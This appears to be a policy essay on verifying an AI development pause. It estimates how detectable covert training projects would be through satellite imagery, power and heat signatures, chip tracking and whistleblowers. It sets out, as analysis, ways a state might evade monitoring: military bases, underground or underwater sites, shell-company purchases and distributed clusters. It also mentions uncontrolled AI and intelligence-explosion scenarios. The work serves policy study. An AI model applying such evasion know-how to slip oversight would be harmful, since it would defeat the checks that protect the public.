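A government that wanted to cheat would have more money and skill than the smugglers described earlier. The IAEA lists ways a country might hide a diversion of nuclear material, such as falsifying records, tampering with surveillance equipment, replacing real items with dummies, and borrowing material from another site during inspections. All of these have equivalents for AI chips, and prosecutors allege that smugglers have already used dummy servers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that a government and all its companies would conspire to cheat. They could rehearse in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment and use only the attacks that worked.

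Worst-case thinking, taken too far, would rule out every agreement. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear history that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. A threshold for significant violations partly achieves this, because inspectors can then tolerate cheating too small to be dangerous. Monitoring plans still need to account for a capable opponent, since the country most likely to attempt a large covert project would probably be good at hiding it.

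Very sensitive monitoring can also accuse the innocent. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules. If each year's checks flag 90% of violators but also 1% of innocent sites, they will produce about ten false alarms a year, and only about 8% of all alarms will be correct. If the parties treat every alarm as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. If they get used to ignoring alarms, a violator can dismiss a real one as a malfunction.

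Under the draft design, the parties would therefore agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, continuing until it was clear whether the cause was a fault or a violation. But each investigation adds to the response time in the inequality.

Governments may also refuse inspections that expose too much. According to Baker, the Soviet Union rejected inspections under its first nuclear arms agreements with the United States because it feared espionage. The two countries had to rely on national technical means, which are a state's own ways of watching another without its consent, such as satellites and intercepted signals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that even basic facts, such as a data centre's location or computing capacity, could reveal other strategic information. AI inspections carry an extra danger because an inspector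 who copied a model's parameters could give another country the capability that the pause was supposed to contain.

### How chances of detection add up

A modest yearly chance of detection becomes large if a covert project has to stay hidden for long enough. If monitors have a chance p of finding it each year, their chance of finding it within n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If monitors have a 30% chance of detecting a project each year, their chance of finding it is about 83% over five years and 97% over ten. But finding it in year five doesn't help if the project succeeds in year two. In the earlier example, monitors had 12 months to find the project, so their chance of finding it in time was 30%. Raising that to 95% would require a 22% chance of detection each month, instead of about 3%.

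The formula also assumes that a project that escapes discovery one year is just as likely to be found the next. Suppose instead that half of all covert projects are careless and have a 60% chance of discovery each year, while the other half are hidden too well to ever be found. The average chance of discovery in the first year is still 30%, but the cumulative chance never exceeds 50%, however long the monitors look.

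Adding layers of monitoring helps less when the same method of concealment can defeat them all. If three layers, such as chip tracking, satellite images and whistleblowers, each catch half of violations and work independently, a violation has a one-in-eight chance of slipping past all three, so together they catch 87.5%. If one method hides the same half of violations from every layer, together they catch only 50%.

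A government could evade monitoring by installing smuggled chips in an existing military base and staffing it with people under strict secrecy rules. The chips would not appear in any register, satellite images might show nothing new, and the staff would have strong reasons to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews and espionage, but they recognise that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. Monitoring may be far less likely to catch a determined state's best plan than to catch a typical violation.

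### Deterrence and the standard for a sole barrier

Monitoring can also prevent violations by persuading governments not to try, and for this it may need only moderate odds of detection. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes development. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating is worth on average

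1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

This equals 2.5 when p, the chance of detection, is about 32%, so compliance is the better choice at any higher p. At 32%, though, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

The payoffs are invented, and the required chance of detection depends heavily on the value of a successful breakout. If a breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the required chance would rise to about 83%. Anthropic considers the incentive to defect quietly "enormous". Governments can also overestimate their ability to avoid detection, so some might cheat even when the odds were against them.

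Catching most cheats takes much more monitoring than deterring a rational one. In Gan's example, where monitors have 12 months to find a covert project, monitoring that would take 31 months on average to find one is enough for deterrence. Keeping the success rate of covert projects down to 5% would require finding them in four months on average.

Monitoring and enforcement must meet a stricter standard if a pause is the only defence against catastrophe. Suppose they stop 87.5% of covert projects, and other defences would prevent a catastrophe in 80% of the rest. Without those other defences, monitoring and enforcement would have to stop 97.5% of projects to make the world equally safe. Repeated attempts raise the standard further. If each of five independent attempts has an 87.5% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all five is only about 51%.

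Nuclear inspections have never had to meet such a demanding standard. All the secret weapons programmes that the IAEA's standard safeguards missed ended before they produced a bomb, because someone else discovered them or the government gave up. Israel bombed a site in Syria several years before the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been an undeclared reactor. Even if a country did acquire a bomb, other nuclear powers could deter it from using the weapon. Threats of retaliation might restrain a government that had built a dangerous AI system, but they would do little against a system that no government controlled.

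### Whether training runs are easier to hide than missile silos

Anthropic claims that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, which is a reason to doubt that monitoring could meet this standard. The company points out that training uses general-purpose inputs, so buying them reveals little. It also says that verifying compliance is harder than detecting a violation, and thinks that even detection would be much more difficult for AI than for other technologies.

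The main counterargument is that a large training run still needs physical chips and buildings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also relied on this point, adding that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The board was less confident about checking what the chips were doing. Experts' estimates of what it would take to develop hardware that could verify chip use between rival states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

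In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) says he thinks Anthropic understated the difficulty. In his view, a pause isn't feasible without control of the chip supply chain, including physical verification. He also notes that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China, which he thinks is unlikely to cooperate.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a training run, which is an activity, with a silo, which is a structure. A satellite can photograph a new data centre much as it can a new silo, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used such pictures to check companies' announcements against what they had built. But a photograph cannot show whether the chips inside a legal data centre are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Anthropic's comparison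 is therefore convincing for a run inside a permitted data centre and much less so for a secret new site as large as today's biggest.

Arms control has also dealt with weapons that were harder to find than silos. The INF Treaty covered the SS-20, a mobile missile that crews could drive to new hiding places. As part of verification, American inspectors stationed at the Votkinsk missile factory X-rayed missiles as they left. Inspectors could similarly monitor production at chip factories, although this would not locate existing chips.

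The difficulty of monitoring also depends on how much computing the parties allow to continue. David (in Somerville) (*Recent work on AI workload verification*, 2026) expects that a treaty signed today would probably require shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a data centre is off, but confirming that one is running only inference is much harder.

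## How visible large data centres are

The usual reply to fears of secret AI development is that frontier projects are too big to hide. In December 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 AI data centres whose computing equipment could draw 15.1 gigawatts between them. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest by power, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Colossus 2 has less, at 946 megawatts, but its computing capacity is greater, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

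A government that wanted to match today's large data centres in secret would have to clear land, build enormous halls, bring in as much electricity as a city uses and remove the same amount of heat. It would also need hundreds of thousands of chips and staff to maintain them. Each of these leaves traces, and a single clear photograph or a report from a technician might be enough to start an investigation. Much of the work happens before training begins, which gives monitors more time to detect it.

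### Construction, heat and electricity

Anyone with an internet connection can watch for new construction. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels ten metres wide, which is enough to show cleared land and large buildings. Sharper commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Covering China once would therefore cost at least $140 million. A large government could easily afford that, and the major powers have satellites of their own.

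The Federation tried out such images on a 100 MW data centre that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The images showed construction yards in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August.

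Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the Chinese site similarly. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. A covert project that started on an empty field might give monitors about 20 months to find it before it trained anything, compared with 12 in the earlier example, where breakout took 18 months in total. A project that moved into an existing building would give them almost no such warning.

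A data centre's heat is harder to conceal than its chips. Nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat, so a large site needs rows of chillers or cooling towers, usually outside the building or on its roof. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for this equipment together with backup generators and an electrical substation, because the combination distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories. They then count and measure the fans to estimate how much computing equipment the cooling could support. About 80% of their power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken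 air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Cooling equipment also shows when a site starts operating. At Horinger, spinning fans left coloured smears in the images, and vapour rose from some of the towers. Thermal cameras can detect the heat directly. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that its satellite images often show a data centre starting up days or weeks before any announcement, though SatVu has an interest in saying so. Its newest satellite, HotSat-2, went into orbit in March 2026 and has a resolution of 3.5 metres.

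The local electricity company usually knows about a large new customer before anyone else, because it has to build the connection. At xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis, the utility published a picture marking two substations, and satellite images later showed a third. The Federation estimated from the third substation's size that it could supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. A foreign government could not count on such help from a utility, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that it might have to get grid data through espionage.

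A developer can avoid the grid by generating power on site, but generators are visible too. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, and photographs from a flight over the site in spring 2025 showed 35. The company removed the extra ones after public complaints. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a hostile state would refuse such a flight. It compares satellites, aircraft and electricity records, and of these only satellites need no cooperation from the suspected country.

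### Equipment orders and staff

Suppliers and banks may learn of a project before it shows up in satellite images. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so even a 130 MW site would cost about $5 billion, two thirds of it for servers and networks. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments monitor customs and financial records for purchases on this scale. They also list ways to evade such monitoring, including buying through shell companies, using older chips and making chips domestically. Chip smugglers have already used shell companies to buy servers worth a few hundred million dollars at a time.

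A large covert training run would need many workers, and any of them could report it at any stage. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for instance by unplugging a network connector and cleaning it.

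Rewards might encourage some of these people to talk. Wasil and colleagues point to the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. But bank employees have much less to fear than engineers on a secret state project, whose families might also be within the government's reach. Whistleblowers could provide the best evidence, including what the chips were doing, but nobody can predict when they would come forward.

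### How much public researchers have found

Epoch AI, a private group working mostly from public sources, estimated on December 3 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. When the project started in November 2025, the database covered only 13 data centres, all of them American, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier dataset that included 500 systems but only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

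Some of the missing half may be visible but uncounted, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also expects to miss many data centres below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of compute. Some larger ones are hard to analyse because their cooling is not obvious from above. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no visible fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

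The 46% is also weak evidence about secret sites, because the owners of the known sites were mostly not hiding them. Epoch AI usually begins with news, company announcements or another database, then uses satellite images to confirm the location and measure the site. After a *New York Times* report mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, its analysts searched images of Madison County and recognised buildings like Amazon's in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio. But the Federation doubts that analysts could reliably find large data centres from images alone, since many look too ordinary.

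Public coverage is worst in China, where monitors of a pause would need it most. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch AI's data, found that only three of 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000. Based on the smuggling estimates described earlier, China had roughly two million at the end of 2025, so these two sites hold about a tenth of its total. American intelligence agencies presumably know about many more sites, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

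### How much power a covert project would need

An H100 draws about 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and other equipment roughly double that. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report by two MIRI researchers, put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, which would make 120 MW for 100,000. Teague and colleagues estimate 150 MW for the same number. With 130 MW as a middle figure, each chip accounts for 1.3 kilowatts, and 500,000 would need

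500,000 × 1.3 kW = 650 MW

Newer chips do more with the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in chip efficiency, while Pilz and colleagues found 1.34 times a year for the leading AI supercomputers. After three years, the same computing capacity would need

650 ÷ 1.6³ ≈ 160 MW, or 650 ÷ 1.34³ ≈ 270 MW

The kind of chip already makes a large difference to how much power a data centre needs. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which uses Nvidia chips, needs about 0.85 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei chips, needs about 2.1. At those rates, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 425 megawatts at Colossus 2 but more than a gigawatt at Horinger. A covert Chinese project would therefore be much easier to spot if it had to use Huawei's current chips than if it could get Nvidia's latest.

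A pause that kept new chips from covert projects would also deny them these efficiency gains, but they could still use better algorithms. If the computation needed kept falling threefold each year, the rate mentioned earlier, a project that needs 650 MW today would need 24 MW after three years with the same chips, or 6 to 10 MW with newer ones. A pause would probably slow that fall.

Some heavy industrial sites draw as much as 650 MW. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that produces 250,000 tonnes a year draws about 400 MW continuously. Some American cryptocurrency mines can draw up to 500 MW, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. A new 650 MW load would still attract attention almost anywhere, but a 160 MW load could plausibly belong to a mine or a metalworks. A 6 MW cluster uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American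 homes.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A 10 MW data centre can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a row of cooling towers would be unusual. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

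The 10 MW figure comes from a single test by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Nothing suggests that the owners had tried to disguise these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that when a state is hiding its work, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

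### Buildings, chips and what the chips compute

People can find a data centre without knowing whether it contains AI chips or what those chips are computing. At Horinger, Epoch AI's analysts can see that only two of the three zones have enough cooling for AI. They cannot see the chips, so they estimate the number from the power supply, the chip models Huawei is likely to have installed and reports of how full the racks are. If the racks were emptier than reported, the estimate would be too high. At Ulanqab, they can say only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Even in the United States, Epoch AI often does not know which AI company is renting a data centre.

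An operator could therefore hide a forbidden training run at a declared site. According to Epoch AI, data centres use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so large swings in demand can have ordinary causes. At Colossus 2, 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only 9% of computing capacity, and they could complete the trillion-parameter run described earlier in about three months. The run would need no new building, substation or shipment of chips, so an outside observer would have no reason to suspect it.

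Baker and colleagues list satellite images only as a less robust supplement to their six layers of verification. To learn what a data centre's chips are doing, monitors would need someone who works there, or inspectors and devices on site.

### False alarms

A search for hidden sites would probably raise even more false alarms than the audits of known sites described earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and the true number is probably higher because the estimate misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories look similar from outside. Suppose there are 1,000 such sites, one of them covert, and a method flags 95% of covert sites but also 5% of innocent ones. The share of alarms that are real is

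0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

Monitors would have to investigate about 50 innocent sites to have a 95% chance of including the covert one. That would be manageable if inspectors had the right to visit them all, but very difficult for an intelligence agency working from abroad. A small covert site would be harder to find, because an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 100 kilowatts, and a 5% error rate among 20,000 of them would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

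Combining methods helps if their mistakes are independent. If an alarm required a site to fail two independent checks, each as accurate as the one above, about 27% of alarms would be real. With three checks, 87% would be real, but the checks would miss the covert site 14% of the time. In practice, many innocent sites would fail several checks for the same reason. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, has rows of fans, gives off a lot of heat and draws steady power all night. Further checks of the outside would do little to distinguish it from an AI data centre, but purchase records or a short visit might.

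### Underground, military and underwater sites

A state hiding a large project would avoid building anything that looked like a data centre. Teague and colleagues suggest that it could use a mine or an excavated cavern, pass the construction off as mining and generate its own power. It would still have to get rid of the heat, and Wasil and colleagues mention pumping it into a large body of water. Putting 130 MW of heat into a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second would warm the water by only about 0.3°C. Monitors would probably have a better chance of noticing the excavation or the power plant, unless both already existed.

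A military base might also have its own power supply. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts. One or a few such reactors could run 100,000 H100s without drawing on the public grid. Diverting them would be expensive and need many people's help, but they think a state could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a distributed training run.

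Underwater sites seem less practical. Teague and colleagues calculated that 100,000 H100s would need about 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed. At a depth of 35 metres, the heat would disperse too much for a satellite to detect, except in very slow currents. In a lake or sheltered inlet, it could warm the surface by 0.7°C to 2.4°C, which would be much easier to detect. Underwater microphones might pick up the transformers' hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But ships and wind farms make similar sounds, and a foreign navy would usually have to enter the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres offshore, to get that close.

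Installing the pods would be the riskiest part. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site would need. Satellites can be used to track these ships and look for any that switch off their transponders. Repairs would also be difficult, because a large training run has frequent faults and nobody can open a sealed pod on the seabed. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underground site, or one inside an ordinary industrial building, would be a much easier way to cheat. The industrial building might be easier to detect once it was running, but its construction and deliveries would look normal.

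### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Because of problems like these, Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on AI chips rather than secret data centres. They expect that a state could hide many clusters of 5,000 chips and connect them for distributed training. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, and hundreds of existing data centres have more power than that. They think this would be feasible even if splitting the run among 20 sites raised its cost by 30%, since a government determined to cheat could pay the difference.

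Chips are also closer than data centres to what a pause would restrict. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of data centre electricity went to computing other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large data centre would have spent most of their time in buildings with no AI chips. Governments would also resist the visits, because some of those buildings might be running classified government networks.

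Chip factories are much easier to find and watch. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that matter for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits. Monitors could record each chip as it left the factory and check that it arrived at a declared site, so a missing shipment would be a warning even if nobody knew where it had gone.

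Chip tracking works only from the day it begins, so it would miss chips already in use. A country with its own chip industry could also divert some of its output unless inspectors were in the factories. Scher and Thiergart therefore want monitors to watch data centre construction as well. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if chip tracking worked perfectly, monitors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. They still expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls. Monitors would probably find a secret site as large as Colossus 2, but could easily miss a few dozen small clusters of older chips.

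## What could be built with hidden or scattered chips

The danger from chips that a search misses depends on how many there are and what their owner could train before anyone found them. The most detailed estimate is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that six forecasters published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and delay it until 2040. This course, called Plan A, begins with a short pause, followed by a long slowdown from January 2030, when companies resume in monitored data centres under a ceiling that both governments raise together.

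Plan A is written as a recommendation, but its effects are meant as predictions. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains that the plan has the United States make only good choices, while China tries to cheat whenever it has a reason to. The plan's estimates of hidden chips therefore assume a competent search and a determined effort to cheat.

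### How many chips a government could hide

Manufacturers' sales records would lead to many of the chips outside the largest data centres. The greater worry is that a government starts setting chips aside before it signs a deal. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began a competent effort one year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate appears in a list of open questions that Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the group's scenario *Plan A*, posted in the discussion under the scenario a day after its release.

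In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Alexander writes that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden.

The figures are compatible when expressed in the same unit. Out of 200 million H100-equivalents, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, or 0.1% to 1.4%. The median of 1.5 million is 0.75% of the total, and the 500,000 in the scenario is 0.25%. Alexander's 1.5% is just above the top of the interval, so it works better as a cautious upper figure than as a central guess. The authors note that the 1.5 million does not account for later detection. They think monitors would very likely find a project with 500,000, though they are less sure of this than of their other conclusions.

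The word "unambiguous" matters because American agencies might suspect a much larger diversion but be unable to prove it, and suspicion alone may not persuade governments to act. An 80% interval also leaves a 20% chance that the true figure lies outside it. If half of that is at the upper end, China would have a one-in-ten chance of being able to hide more than 1.4%, which is a lot of risk for a pause with no other safeguards.

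The hidden share might be larger if a pause began now. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate were 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the interval. The same chips would be only 0.33% of the stock projected for 2029 in the scenario. Not all of them would stay hidden, since American agencies could find some and China could declare others. But an earlier deal would miss the three years of rapid growth in chips with known locations that would shrink the hidden share by 2029.

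A project with 0.25% of the world's compute would have half a million H100-equivalents, nearly half the computing capacity of Colossus 2. It could finish the trillion-parameter training run described earlier in about 17 days.

### How long a hidden project would take to catch up

A covert project with few chips can wait for algorithmic progress to make them sufficient. Let R be the factor by which its compute falls short of what developers used for the best model before the pause, and g the factor by which the compute needed for the same capability falls each year. The project can match the old model after

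t = ln R ÷ ln g

years. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development. A covert project with 500,000 has 1/200 of that half. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the project catches up in about 4.8 years. If it falls 1.5-fold a year, catching up takes about 13 years. The same calculation for other points in the interval gives:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world AI compute | Years if the need falls threefold a year | Years if it falls 1.5-fold a year |
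|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 5.7 | 15.3 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3.3 | 8.8 |

The largest stockpile is fourteen times the size of the smallest, but it shortens the wait by less than half. Moving from the slower rate of progress to the faster one shortens it by almost two thirds. A better estimate of how quickly methods would improve during a pause would therefore help more than a better count of hidden chips.

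Both rates are assumptions. Threefold is the estimate that Scher and colleagues used for recent years, when companies could run as many large experiments as they could afford. The slower rate is a guess at how fast progress would be if they could not. A reply to readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario gives it some support. In it, one of the authors imagines a covert project making "an OOM or two" of algorithmic progress between 2030 and 2040. An OOM (order of magnitude) is a factor of ten, so this would be 1.26-fold to 1.58-fold a year.

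Some current measures show much faster improvement. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a later post on Alexander's blog, says the price of AI output falls about fortyfold a year. If the compute needed for training fell that fast, a project with 1/200 of the compute would catch up in about 17 months. But prices also fall because of better chips and competition between sellers, and they reflect the cost of running a model, not training one. Fortyfold is therefore a poor estimate of g, though it is a reason not to treat threefold as the maximum.

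Comparing the covert project with the whole industry also overstates the wait, because one company trained the old frontier model with only part of the industry's compute. If the leading company had a fifth of all research compute, the covert project would have 1/40 as much as the leader and would catch up in 3.4 years at the faster rate or 9.1 years at the slower one.

Chip failures would lengthen the wait. One reader of the announcement thought AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year and the project could not replace them, the wait would grow from 4.8 years to about 6 at the faster rate, and from 13 to about 29 at the slower one. A project that expected slow progress would therefore need a steady supply of new chips, which monitors would be more likely to notice than a single diversion before the deal.

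All of this assumes the project has to train its own model. A government might already have a copy of the best one, built by a company under its control or stolen by its spies. It could then skip the years of catching up and use its chips to improve that model. Larsen lists as an open question whether anyone could tell early on that theft of model parameters is preventable. In the scenario, the governments quickly become confident that it is and lift the pause, but he writes that they would otherwise have to stay paused. He also wants better ways to limit how much a developer can learn by training on another model's outputs. A pause that depended on long breakout times would therefore also depend on information security.

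### From the old frontier to a dangerous system

After matching the old frontier, the project would still have to reach a dangerous capability, unless the best models were already close to one when the pause began. Recursive self-improvement could make this last stage short. The AI Futures Project expects a shortage of compute to slow this process, which it calls an intelligence explosion. Its best guess is that with a tenth of the compute, the explosion would be six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

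If the same relation held for larger shortages, which is an extrapolation, a project with R times less compute would go slower by a factor of

6^(log₁₀ R)

For R = 200, the slowdown is about 62-fold, with a range of 18 to 120 across the interval. An explosion that would take six months with the whole industry's research compute would take the covert project about 31 years, with a range of 9 to 60. This roughly matches Alexander's report that, by the group's calculations, a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

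How long a covert project would need depends heavily on how fast an intelligence explosion would be at full speed. If the explosion would take one month, the covert project would need about five years, or only 18 months at the low end of the interval. Larsen attributes most of the uncertainty in the group's estimate to not knowing the current rate of software progress. He adds that several members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario.

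The test for robust monitoring can be applied to these times. Suppose that governments need six months to respond, that monitors have a 30% chance of finding the project each year, as in the earlier example, and that matching the old frontier is dangerous in itself. If breakout takes 13 years, monitors have about a 99% chance of finding the project in time. If it takes 4.8 years, the chance is 78%. If the project starts with a stolen model and needs only two years, the chance falls to 41%. The same quality of monitoring could therefore be excellent or inadequate, depending on numbers that nobody has measured well.

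### Methods that leak to the hidden project

Chips are hard to smuggle past inspectors in large numbers, but a covert project can read any published research, and Plan A would require developers to make all their AI research public. Plan A would therefore let legal developers improve mainly by adding chips and would restrict progress in methods, because a covert project would learn any new method but could not copy the chips. Larsen also suggests encouraging methods that work well only at large scale, so that they would help only legal developers.

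How well this would work depends on what share of progress needs scale. One reader of the announcement put it at about 90%. Taken literally, and starting from the threefold rate, that figure would leave a small project improving only about 1.12-fold a year, and a project with 1/200 of the compute would need almost 50 years to catch up. But half a million H100-equivalents is still a large cluster in absolute terms, and methods that need "large scale" by today's standards might work on it.

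Another reader raised the more serious concern that, if researchers kept publishing freely, someone might discover a learning method so efficient that a superhuman system could run on modest hardware. Limits on data centres would then achieve little. This reader wanted secrecy rules like those the United States has long applied to military radar. One of the authors replied that such rules might have some benefits and that he was open to them if governments had the will, but that restricting what researchers can say would also make the public worse at judging the risks.

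The reader's plan would station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that both governments would then know about any such method, and either could use it in secret. Pausing research as well as training would make finding such a method less likely, but a covert project could still find one. That discovery would be the hardest to detect and would benefit the people most willing to use it.

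Adding legal chips is risky because, if the deal collapsed, developers could quickly turn the extra compute to the research it had held back. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, calls these chips "dry tinder". Plan A acknowledges that limiting chips instead might be easier to enforce, and Larsen would like someone to write a scenario in which governments do this.

### Starting late, and using AI as the workforce

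A covert project becomes more dangerous the later the deal begins, because it starts with better AI systems. Timing is measured here against the Automated Coder milestone, which the AI Futures Project defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One author told readers that hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal came at or after this point. He thought that things looked very good if it came a year earlier, as in the scenario, and that an even earlier start would be better still.

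In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, so a deal in 2029 may be too late. If he is right, a deal would have to begin by mid-2027 to leave the one-year margin that the scenario assumes.

AI systems that do research could also speed up a covert project after it had begun. Suppose its methods improve 1.5-fold a year for five years, and then its own systems do enough of the research to raise the rate to threefold. The project would match the old frontier after a total of about 8 years instead of 13. These figures are invented, but they show that assuming a constant rate can overestimate the time a project needs if it gets better at research as it goes.

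A commenter on Larsen's post compared the chips to human brains. If running a brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run 1.5 million brains, or 15,000 at a hundred times normal speed. The commenter worried that these brains could do decades of learning in a few months. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ widely, and nobody knows how to build such a simulation, so the comparison is weak evidence of what AI systems could do with the same chips. An author argued in reply that under Plan A the legal projects would have far more chips, and that the 1.5 million figure did not account for detection. This answers the worry that a covert project would overtake its monitored rivals, but it does not show that the project would be harmless, and under a full pause no monitored rivals would be advancing ahead of it.

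### Why a full pause gives a small project more time and more to gain

Plan A assumes that legal AI development continues, so its estimates may be too reassuring for a strict pause. On the AI Futures Project's announcement page, a reader suggested dismantling the factories that make AI chips and the machines inside them. The reader thought rebuilding the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to repair the agreement if it broke down. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would have little strategic value under Plan A, might have a great deal under a full halt. He suggested that by 2040 such a project could be a few years from automating AI research while negotiations about how to restart dragged on.

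The reader was less worried, and thought that governments that had blown up their own chip factories would have shown they were serious and would probably not try to cheat. The reader put the chance that spies would uncover a cheat at more than 70%, and expected an air strike to follow. The reader also thought that even an AI system smarter than any other would probably need to build robots and more chips before it could threaten anyone, and that satellites would detect this in a world with few of either.

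A 70% chance of detection might deter a cautious government, but it is well below what would be needed if a pause were the only barrier to catastrophe. The argument about robots is also weaker for AI-designed viruses and cyberattacks than for drone armies, because they don't require factories.

### Training one model at many sites

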